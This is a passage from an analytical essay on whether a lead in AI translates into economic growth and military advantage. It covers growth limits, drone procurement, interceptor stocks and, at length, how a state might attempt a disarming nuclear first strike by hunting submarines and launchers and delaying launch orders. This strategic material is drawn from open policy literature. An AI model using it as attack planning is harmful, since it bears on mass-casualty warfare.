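An economy that doubles every year reaches this limit after log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 years. He expects that AI will probably have learned to do the remaining tasks by then. The calculation assumes that anyone can do the work. If only a quarter of the workforce could, the limit would be fivefold growth, and the economy would reach it after 2.3 years.

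Erdil and Besiroglu provide a more general formula. If *f* is the share of tasks that stay human and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1−*ρ*)/*ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number that measures how well plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. The more negative *ρ* is, the worse the bottleneck. In the extreme case, where tasks are needed in fixed proportions, the formula reduces to 1/*f*, which is Binder's limit. With *f* = 0.1 and *ρ* = −1, a value within the range economists have estimated for machines and labour, output could grow 100-fold. With *f* = 0.25 and *ρ* = −2, it could grow only eightfold. Unlimited machine labour is a generous assumption, though, since chips and robots would remain scarce for years.

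These limits would allow an enormous industrial expansion, but they could still erase a lead. Suppose the limit is 20-fold and the leader is two years ahead of an equal rival. When the leader reaches the limit, the rival has grown only fivefold, giving the leader a 4 to 1 advantage. Two years later, the rival reaches the limit too, and they are level. To keep its advantage, the leader has to automate the last tasks before the rival catches up. Human bottlenecks would also favour countries with more people. Binder thinks a small country with automated industry could outproduce a much more populous one without it, but if both had automated 95% of tasks, the larger workforce would support more output.

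### Forecasts and evidence so far

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, which means doubling in 2.6 years or less. They give it about even odds of happening by the end of this century. They think regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and AI that people can't trust are each unlikely to prevent it, though they caution against high confidence.

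An automated economy's growth would depend heavily on the price of AI labour. They estimate that the computing hardware and electricity to replace one average worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, a country could grow by 30% a year if it saved 20% of its output, as many Western countries have done. If matching a human brain takes ten times as much computing power, which they consider possible, the country would have to save all its output. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, but it also leaves out future falls in hardware prices, which could reduce the $15,000 figure tenfold or more over 10 to 20 years.

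The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth rely on a model in which adding more capital never brings diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu's case needs a somewhat weaker assumption. They calculate that growth could still accelerate if a 1% increase in machines and AI workers raised output by only 0.68%, because better technology would make up the difference. The figure appears to be higher in today's economies, but nobody has measured it in an economy where machines do all the work while land and energy run short.

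Most economists expect far less growth from AI than Binder does. He cites an analysis by a Nobel laureate, evidently Daron Acemoglu, that put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1% over a decade. Binder objects that the analysis essentially assumed AI would stay as it was in 2023. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Binder assumes that AI can do all human work and the low forecast assumes that it can't. Economic theory doesn't settle how AI will affect growth either. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys models in which AI slows growth, raises it permanently, or makes it accelerate without limit.

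The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did, though it acknowledges that AI's future impact is uncertain. The Council calculates that AI investment raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025, according to AI News' *White House predicts AI growth with comparison industrial and artificial intelligence revolutions* (2026).

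That figure is already larger than the low forecast for a whole decade, but the two measure different things. GDP includes spending on new data centres in the year that companies build them, even if nobody ever uses the models inside. Evidence that AI use has raised output would have to show workers or factories producing more with the same resources. Binder's examples from 2026 are mixed. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but he compares Claude's attempts at running a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand, and he hasn't managed to automate his own job.

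## Turning better AI into stronger armed forces

Before a new weapon can help win a war, an armed force has to test it, buy it and have enough of it made. Soldiers then have to learn to use it, officers have to work out tactics for it, and the supply system has to replace whatever the enemy destroys. Better AI might speed up some of these steps far more than others.

### How long it takes to field a simple drone

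The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones, should show American procurement near its fastest, because the drones are simple and officials designed the programme to avoid the usual slow purchasing process. The programme asked companies for proposals on 17 December 2025 and scheduled its first trial for two months later, according to its website. Soldiers flew the competing drones after only two hours of training on each, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). In early March the Pentagon named 11 winners, which were to share orders for 30,000 drones worth up to $150 million, according to DroneXL (2026).

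Testing and selection had taken less than three months, but production was slower. The winners were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 the Pentagon had actually ordered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Only three companies had finished. The ban on Chinese parts probably caused the delays by leaving motors, batteries, chips and other components in short supply.

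The designs improved much faster than production did. In the first trial, only 24% of the drones flew 10 km. About six months later, all 11 models that the Pentagon tested at long distance reached 15 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Better AI would most obviously help with design, which wasn't what delayed this programme.

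The first 13,440 drones took a little over eight months from the request for proposals, about as long as the American lead in AI. The second order, for about 60,000 drones, should go faster if the parts makers have expanded by then.

In 2026 the Pentagon sent its Middle East command more than 24,000 counter-drone systems but only about 1,300 long-range attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). These figures don't show how well the systems work, but they suggest that an army can field countermeasures at least as quickly as the weapons they are meant to stop.

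### Getting new models to the troops

Software needs no factory, so armed forces might adopt it much faster than drones. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to make the newest AI models available to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He also started seven projects, including one to build AI agents that help plan and run battles and another to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to give its first demonstration with real users.

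Setting these deadlines doesn't show that anyone has met them. Even if the first demonstrations happen on schedule, they would take up most of a four-to-nine-month lead. A new board can waive rules that get in the way, but not laws. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress set its own binding requirements in the same year's defence act.

Installing a model is also much easier than getting an army to rely on it. A former defence official told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main problem is turning prototypes into tools that troops trust in operations. To do that, the Pentagon needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to old equipment that wasn't designed for AI. OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war.

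A country's lead in AI may not carry over to its armed forces, because the government may not get to use the country's best model. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Cipher Brief concludes that an American lead of a few months is almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. This doesn't follow unless the rival absorbs it faster. If the leader's army takes *A* months to put a new model to use and the rival's takes *R* months, then

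**military lead = capability lead + *R* − *A***

Suppose one country has a seven-month lead in AI capability. If both armies need two years to put a new capability into use, the leader's army will have it seven months before the rival's. But if the rival needs only one year, its army will have it five months before the leader's. Military advantage therefore depends heavily on which army adapts faster, and that may have little to do with which country has the best laboratories.

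### What makes an innovation hard to adopt

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. The cost depends on the price of each item and on whether a civilian market already makes the technology and pays for its development. Organisational change can mean new training, new kinds of units and new career paths, often to the disadvantage of the officers in charge.

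An innovation that is expensive but fits existing habits favours rich, established powers. Fewer adopt one that requires deep reorganisation, and those who manage it can keep their advantage for longer. Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, is very cheap, and newer militant groups took it up readily, but older groups with settled ways of operating, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

Small drones are cheap, and civilian industry makes most of their parts, so the theory correctly predicts that they would spread quickly. Frontier AI is extremely expensive to develop but fairly cheap to use. For most armies, paying for it will probably be easier than making the organisational changes it requires, such as letting software make decisions that a colonel used to make.

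This partly supports people who expect a lead to matter. If using AI well requires years of reorganisation, the first army to manage it could stay ahead long after its rivals had equally good models. But that army might not belong to the country that built the best model. An army at war has much stronger reasons to reorganise than one at peace, and a young service may have fewer habits to give up.

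### Weisiger's case against easy victories

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that even an army that had fully adopted superior AI would find it hard to win quickly against a capable opponent. He accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages, but thinks people overstate them because they overlook how opponents behave.

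In war, each side learns to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker must choose between two valleys, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender picks a valley by tossing a coin, the attacker will find the chosen route undefended half the time. A smarter attacker can't do better, because a coin toss has no pattern to discover.

Great feats of generalship have usually been gambles. In 1940 Germany misled France and Britain about where its main attack would come, then sent its army through the Ardennes forest. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner and moved their forces back, they could have encircled the German army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might pick out the best gamble available, but it would still be gambling. A newly deployed military AI might also have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit.

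Defenders can also spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An attacker that concentrates its forces to break through becomes an easy target. AI that could simulate the battle accurately might find the route through the defences with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose many soldiers and machines.

Weisiger takes the argument from speed more seriously. If AI acted far faster than people, it could coordinate drone swarms to overwhelm local defences, or track everything that moved on the battlefield. But the other side would make any system this effective its main target. Modern firepower is so destructive that no system would survive for long, so the AI-led army would need constant replacements. The speed of its factories and supply lines would then limit its power.

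He expects AI to widen the gap between advanced armies and those unprepared for modern war. He expects much smaller gains against an advanced army that lacks AGI but could still have a lot of fast, narrower AI. AI would also make well-supplied defenders even harder to dislodge. Even victory on the battlefield might not bring obedience. The United States had plenty of military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't impose the form of government it wanted.

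### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is Weisiger's main evidence that every innovation provokes a response. Drones there have become far more numerous and very short-lived. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Ukraine is expected to make six to seven million drones in 2026, or at least 500,000 a month, most of them attack drones that can fly only once.

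A weapon can fail most of the time and still dominate a battlefield if it is cheap and plentiful. In February 2025, Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilot. Yet they also credited small drones with 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

Jamming accounts for many of the failures. An ordinary FPV drone receives its pilot's commands by radio, and a jammer drowns out the signal. Both sides responded by guiding some drones through a long, thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block and which emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. A Ukrainian-designed drone of this kind, with up to 20 km of cable, won the Pentagon's first trial with 99.3 points out of 100. The runner-up scored 87.5.

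The cable adds weight and can break. It also doesn't help against netting, which both armies were hanging over important supply roads by 2025. Better software might help a drone find gaps in the netting or pick a different target, but the defender can usually add more netting for much less than a new generation of drones costs.

In *No, AI will not win the next war*, published in The Hill, two US Air Force majors point out that Russia and Ukraine have both used AI on an unprecedented scale without either gaining a decisive advantage. This is good evidence about armies with similar technology but much weaker evidence about armies with a large gap between them, because neither side has been years ahead of the other in AI. Ukraine also had Western help, and both armies had time during the war to copy each other's ideas.

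### Production, losses and quality

When an army keeps losing and replacing drones at a steady rate, the number in service depends on how many it makes and how long they last:

**drones in service = monthly production × average life in months**

The table is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Force | Monthly production | Average life | Drones in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, before better AI | 100,000 | Half a month | 50,000 |
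| Leader, after AI doubles the life of its drones | 100,000 | One month | 100,000 |
| Rival with three times the output | 300,000 | Half a month | 150,000 |
| Same rival, if the leader's AI also halves the life of its drones | 300,000 | A quarter of a month | 75,000 |

Even if AI doubles the life of every drone the leader builds, a rival that builds three times as many will still have 50% more in service. Better AI can make up for this disadvantage, but only if it also gets better at destroying the rival's drones. The rival needs just one cheap countermeasure that brings the leader's drones back to their old lifespan.

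The number in service also doesn't show how well each drone fights. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes an example from a RAND report on AI and war. In it, 950 drones defeat an air force of 300 far more complex autonomous jets, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost.

The result comes from a model that dates back to the First World War, usually known as Lanchester's square law. It assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, so having more of them both increases a side's firepower and spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. Fighting strength is then quality multiplied by the square of the number:

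- jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

By this rule, an aircraft has to be nine times as good to make up for being outnumbered three to one. The drones would destroy every jet, and about 300 drones would be left.

This result depends on the assumption about who can fire at whom. If the jets could use their speed and sensors to fight the drones a few at a time, strength would depend on quality multiplied by the number itself. The jets would then win easily, with a strength of 2,700 to the drones' 950. Better AI might be especially useful for arranging such fights, so the model doesn't show that numbers always beat quality. The RAND researchers recommend using AI to support large numbers of weapons, but also deception and mission command, in which junior commanders decide how to carry out an order. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future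 Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) also recommends resilience to cyberattack.

### Running out of interceptors

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed how quickly even a rich country can use up advanced weapons. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in the first five weeks. Patriot is one of the main American ground-based systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. At the existing production rate of about 600 interceptors a year, replacing those fired would take nearly three years.

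A country that leads in AI could win a smaller war and come out of it more exposed to its main rival. Missile defences mostly worked in the war with Iran, but the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in July that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its pre-war stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). It had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452. CSIS analysts Mark Cancian and Park warn in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that these losses make the United States less ready for a war with China.

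The Pentagon and its suppliers plan large increases. The table uses figures from Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* and Cancian and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

| Weapon | Recent yearly output | Planned yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor (newest type) | About 600–650 | 2,000 by the end of 2030 |
| THAAD interceptor | 96 | 400 |
| SM-6 naval interceptor | About 125 | Over 500 |
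| Tomahawk cruise missile | Under 200 | Over 1,000 |

Patriot missile production was already growing before the war. It roughly doubled in a little over three years, from about 300 a year in early 2022 to 620 in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem. Rakiety PAC-3 MSE nie mogą powstać bez krytycznych dostaw*. Reaching 2,000 a year by the end of 2030 would require doubling about every three years, so even a $58.6 billion contract barely speeds up the trend.

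Cancian and Park say that the problem is now time rather than money, and they break the delay into stages. For the air-launched cruise missiles in the 2027 budget, they expect the Pentagon to need six months to sign a contract. The first missile should arrive 36 months later, and the last one 11 months after that:

6 + 36 + 11 = **53 months**

If AI made contracting instantaneous, the order would still take 47 months. To save much more time, AI would have to shorten production, where a few specialised suppliers cause some of the delays. Rocket motors and seekers, the devices that guide a missile to its target, are especially scarce. *1000억달러 주문에도 미사일 부족"⋯美 방산업계 병목* (정, 2026) explains that new suppliers also have to pass military quality tests, and cites a forecast that much of the extra output will come only after 2028.

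Some of this delay is probably avoidable. Boeing made more than 1,000 Patriot seekers in 12 months against a target of 850, according to UNN's *Boeing sharply ramps up production of missile components for Patriot* (2026). Oliverio's *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also arranged a second source of Patriot rocket motors. Part of the 36 months is spent waiting behind other customers, and a government can shorten that wait by putting its own orders first.

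AI could also make existing stocks last longer. A new American command system is already designed to avoid wasting expensive interceptors on easy targets. If better AI let a crew fire one interceptor instead of two, the stock would cover twice as many targets without new factories. Software could make this change within weeks, but commanders would need a lot of confidence in it before giving up the second shot.

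### Where Weisiger's argument could fail

The argument is weakest if AI speeds up adaptation as well as fighting. The Pentagon told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the winning drone companies would revise their designs with frontline units every week or month. Suppose a leader with much better AI sent its drones new software every week, and its rival needed two months to answer each version. The leader would be using the ninth version by the time the rival could counter the first. New software can also reach drones already at the front without resupply. But the leader has this advantage only if each countermeasure is specific to one version, which is true of some jamming but not of nets.

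Unpredictability may also protect a defender less than Weisiger suggests. In the example of the two valleys, choosing by coin toss works only if the attacker can't see where the troops go. With good enough sensors and faster movement, the attacker could wait for the defender to choose and then take the other valley every time. Luck also matters less in a war of many small battles than in one large battle. An army with a 60% chance of winning each of 100 independent engagements has about a 97% chance of winning most of them. Real engagements aren't independent, since the enemy learns from each one, but a small advantage could add up quickly if the enemy learned slowly.

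Finally, a war might end before resupply mattered. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that, after 2030, AGI will entirely control the decisive early engagements, and that any army that keeps people involved in its decisions will lose. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects superhuman AI to disrupt war immediately and totally. No war between well-armed opponents has gone this way, but if these forecasts are right, monthly production matters much less than the weapons each side has on the first day.

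A leader hoping for such a victory would have to build up its stocks beforehand and trust AI with decisions that AI had never made in a major war. It would also need an opponent whose forces it could defeat before they dispersed.

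## Destroying a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used

A country can lose every conventional battle and still threaten the winner with nuclear weapons. To remove that threat by force, a leader in AI would need a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three routes by which a state could escape nuclear retaliation:

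- It could find and destroy the whole arsenal, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike".
- It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, command posts and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order nuclear use.
- It could build missile defences strong enough to make the rival's threat to retaliate empty.

An attacker would probably use all three together, because each makes up for failures in the others. If launch orders reach a submarine an hour late, searchers have another hour to find it. If interceptors can stop twenty missiles, the attack can still succeed when searchers miss a few launchers.

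Pimpale makes the fullest case that AI could make such an attack feasible. He thinks the obstacle has been cost rather than physics, and that AI able to do most engineering work could remove it by the mid-2030s. In his view, only the United States and China could attempt it, and either would need two to five years to prepare after gaining a large enough lead. If the lead is only four to nine months, the attack could work only if the rival's countermeasures also take years.

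### Attacking without warning

Pimpale thinks the attacker's best chance comes in peacetime, when China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at known airfields, and many of their missile submarines in port, where satellites can see them. The attacker then has to find only the few submarines at sea and hit the other forces before they can launch. In a crisis, the launchers leave their garrisons and more submarines sail, so the attacker has far more to find.

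In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out what an American surprise attack on Russia would take. According to Pimpale's summary of their study, they assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 aim points, including silos, garrisons and airfields, or more than three warheads for each. To get enough submarines into position, the US Navy would keep some at sea past the end of their patrols while their replacements sailed on schedule, so Russia would notice only that a few submarines were late returning.

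Pimpale finds this broadly plausible, but he doubts that the United States could ready three-quarters of its bombers without Russia noticing. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union ran an intelligence operation to look for such signs. If even one leak occurred during the months of preparation, Russia would move its launchers out of their garrisons.

A rival that fears its opponent's progress in AI can keep more submarines at sea and more launchers on the move all the time, even if it sees no sign that an attack is being prepared. This is expensive and makes accidents more likely, but it needs no advanced technology and takes much less time than building a satellite network.

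### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other underwater. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that missile submarines will remain reliable second-strike forces for at least the next 20 years.

His first reason is that a searcher has to find, identify and follow several submarines at once through background noise, jamming and decoys, and any algorithm can extract only so much from such data. The second is that new sensors and underwater drones help the defender more than the attacker, because a navy can install and maintain them far more easily near its own coast than near a distant enemy's.

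Cote (2019) points out that a submarine's safety depends on whose it is and who is looking for it. American missile submarines sail alone across tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to detect and mostly stay in "bastions", waters near home that ships, aircraft and shore defences protect. American forces searching there would have a much smaller area to cover but would be in danger the whole time. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to send than it used to, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985 by Stefanick's count.

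The table gives the main search methods and the limits that Pimpale reports for them.

| Method | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | The submarine's own noise | Ocean noise hides quiet submarines |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | Range of perhaps 50–100 km; reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic sensors | Disturbance from the steel hull | About 6 km for a sensitive Chinese design |
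| Satellite radar | The wake on the surface | Works best on shallow or fast submarines; can't see through ice |
| Satellite lidar, which uses laser light | The hull itself | Depth of about 200 metres; blocked by cloud and ice |

AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, which might reveal a submarine that no single sensor could identify. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* warns that progress in methods other than sonar could expose missile submarines to pre-emptive attack.

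Covering the ocean would still take an enormous number of short-range sensors. One with a range of 6 km covers about 113 square kilometres at a time. To watch 30 million square kilometres of open ocean, a navy would need

30,000,000 ÷ 113 ≈ **265,000 sensors**

even if their areas never overlapped. A bastion of a million square kilometres would need only about 9,000, but the defender would be looking for them.

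An attacker also has to keep track of a submarine after finding it. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine up to 2.25 miles (3.6 km) away. An hour after a satellite spots it, a submarine moving at 9 km an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 250 square kilometres. The attacker would need at least six depth charges to cover this circle. After ten hours, it would need more than 600.

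An attacker could try to follow each submarine continuously with an underwater drone. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that reliable AI could eventually coordinate swarms of these drones, although sending data from deep water in real time is still a long way off. Small drones also can't easily carry enough power for a long pursuit. A submarine can expose a pursuer by sailing past friendly sensors or warships, a tactic the Soviet navy called "delousing". The defender can also play recordings of submarines underwater to create false targets.

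Experts disagree about which of these methods AI would improve. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examines technologies including quantum sensors and sensors in space, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar would make submarines easier to detect, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to them highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale thinks submarines could stay hidden if only sonar improved, and expects the main threat to come from satellites combined with drones and other sensors. If Sanchez is right about satellites and Pimpale is right about sonar, the submarines are fairly safe.

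Pimpale objects that forecasts like Stefanick's overlook how unequal the two sides' research could become. He thinks a leader in AI might build a surveillance network in two to four years, whereas a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design. The rival would be exposed for years if quieter submarines were its only defence, but it would have quicker options, including decoys, jamming and better protection for its bastions.

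The Soviet navy fell behind in this way during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass American underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy cites work that found the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but he adds that the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

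### Finding mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that can hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting. An attacker would have to find these trucks deep inside enemy territory and destroy nearly all of them within minutes or hours. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them much faster. Photographs from Beijing's military parades could help train the AI to recognize China's missile trucks.

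Missile trucks need other vehicles and crews to support them, which makes them easier to find. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) explains that guards travel in their own vehicles and that most countries keep the missile crew and the warhead crew separate. Their movements and messages can reveal the missile's location. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), also from the institute, concluded that the United States and others were becoming better able to attack such forces.

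Radar satellites pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale, so a launcher can move after one has passed and hide before the next arrives. The United States plans to start launching a denser network that would close these gaps in 2028, and China is working on the same capability. Pimpale thinks the technology is mature enough to build without better AI, so an AI lead would matter less for finding launchers than for finding submarines.

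MacDonald (2021) describes the competition between nuclear forces and the weapons that threaten them as having gone on since the nuclear age began. His 2025 study of mobile missiles, which Pimpale and Lalwani both use, covers ways to keep launchers hidden:

- **Covered roads.** Fine metal mesh blocks radar, and cloth over the mesh blocks cameras.
- **Decoys.** A country with 100 launchers could add four convincing fakes for each. An attacker that wanted to aim two warheads at every target would then need 1,000 warheads instead of 200.
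- **Attacks on satellites.** In a crisis, the defender could destroy or blind satellites and move its launchers while nobody was watching. This could provoke the attack it feared.

Pimpale expects that a defender could put up mesh and decoys within months. The attacker could respond with satellite lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, and the defender could then seal its tunnels or run its trucks on electricity. Each round puts a greater burden on the defender, which could end up confining its launchers to special tunnels and losing the advantage of using ordinary roads. But the attacker would still have to guess where in the tunnels the launchers were.

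Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about China's DF-31 missiles and a proposed American space radar. Simple countermeasures might prevent continuous tracking, but the American arsenal was so large that it could still destroy the missiles. Neither country could be fully confident of the outcome. Satellites have improved greatly since then, but the doubt remains. It matters more to the attacker, who has to decide whether to start the war.

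AI can also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could make military deception good enough to offset the attacker's better surveillance. He also argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. The argument about deception seems stronger, because it doesn't require the defender's AI to be as good as the attacker's. A simple program can choose random times and routes for launchers, and false signals can spoil the data that the attacker's AI learns from.

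### Destroying silos in time

Silos don't move, so the attacker needs accuracy and speed. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius within which half of the warheads land. Citing a 2017 study by Lieber and Press, Pimpale reports that many countries already have shorter-range missiles for which this radius is 50 metres. A 5-kiloton warhead with that accuracy could destroy a hardened silo, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough if the radius were 10 to 15 metres. AI could help by improving guidance software, which takes far less construction than a satellite network.

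Smaller warheads would make an attack easier for leaders to contemplate. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions at American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. Pimpale thinks that highly accurate, very small warheads could reduce the death toll to tens of thousands. This seems optimistic for a complete attack, because bomber bases are closer to cities than silos are. The 1986 study estimated that attacking those bases would kill another 4.2 to 6.7 million people immediately, although smaller warheads would reduce that number too.

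Even an accurate strike cannot destroy missiles that have already been launched. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires when its satellites and radars show an attack coming, before anything has exploded. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy and a Chinese military document both allow this. The United States also keeps this option, though it has long preferred to wait for a confirmed explosion.

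Missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. But a submarine near the coast could fire a missile on a low path and hit a target 3,000 km inland within 10 minutes. Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand a warning and respond. On these figures, the first warheads would arrive at least five minutes before Russia's leaders ordered a launch.

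The attacker could try to gain more time by hacking warning systems or jamming communications. It could also attack during a solar storm, when equipment failures would look natural. Pimpale estimates that killing the rival's leaders would add about 10 minutes while someone else took over their authority.

A rival could respond by deciding faster whether to launch, but this would make it more likely to act on a false alarm. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser received a call reporting hundreds of missiles on their way to the United States. A minute before he planned to wake Carter, another call told him that the warning was false. If a rival believed it would lose its nuclear forces if it waited five minutes, it might launch before learning that a warning was false.

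### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker may need only minutes of confusion to destroy silos, but it might have to block launch orders for hours to hunt down submarines and mobile launchers.

The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio stations. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale calculates that a 9.6-megaton bunker-busting bomb could destroy even the deepest bunkers he lists. But existing bombs of this type are so heavy that only bombers can carry them, and a bomber would struggle to reach a target far inland.

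Communication with submarines is more vulnerable. Only very low radio frequencies reach underwater, and the stations that transmit them are large and easy to find. The United States also has aircraft that can transmit to submarines, but it has not kept them constantly in the air since 1991. The aircraft transmit with about 200 kilowatts, a ninth as much as a land station, so an attacker could jam them with its own stations. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines. It might also delay orders to mobile launchers if it destroyed communications satellites. Blocking orders to silos would be much harder, because a country can cheaply connect them with many buried cables.

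Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, though also the hardest to assess. AI might help most by finding weaknesses in their software, much of which is old and almost certainly flawed. Keeping computers off the internet doesn't fully protect them, since the Stuxnet virus reached isolated machines.

A country's nuclear command networks are probably among its best protected. A defender can run several at once, with different software in each, and use its own AI to find and fix flaws. The attacker would also have to break in early and stay hidden until the day of the attack. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it could repair the flaw and raise its alert level. It might also mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

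Even cutting every connection between a country's leaders and its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander would open it after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate. American presidents have also delegated some nuclear authority to military officers in advance, though the details are secret.

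The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says its designers meant it to retaliate automatically. Pimpale says it only passed authority to officers in a bunker, and cites a retired Soviet general who recalled that planners had rejected full automation as too dangerous. Either way, killing the leaders would not have been enough to prevent retaliation, though it might have gained the attacker some time.

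### The chance of destroying everything

An attacker can be very good at destroying each weapon and still be likely to miss one. If it has a probability *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* submarines, and the attempts are independent, it destroys all of them with probability *pⁿ*. For ten submarines and a 95% chance against each, that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ **60%**

The attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each submarine to have a 99% chance of destroying all ten. The table repeats the calculation for three submarines, as in a surprise attack, and for ten submarines plus 100 mobile launchers, as in a crisis.

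| Targets to find | Chance of destroying all, at 95% each | Chance of destroying all, at 99% each | Chance needed against each for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 110 | 0.4% | 33% | 99.99% |

The table shows why surprise matters so much and how much a rival gains simply by sending its forces out of their bases.

In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because one cause could make many of them fail together. The rival might have a secret way to hide all its submarines, or the attacker's AI might have a flaw that affects every search. Suppose there is a 4% chance of such a problem, and otherwise the attacker has a 99% chance against each submarine. Its overall chance against any one submarine is still about 95%. But its chance of destroying all ten is

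0.96 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ **87%**

Shared failures therefore make complete success more likely than it would be if each failure were independent, but they limit what better sensors can achieve. With a 4% chance of a shared failure, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 96%, even if it otherwise finds every submarine. To reach 99%, the attacker would have to be at least 99% sure that its rival had no secret countermeasure that would work against the whole search.

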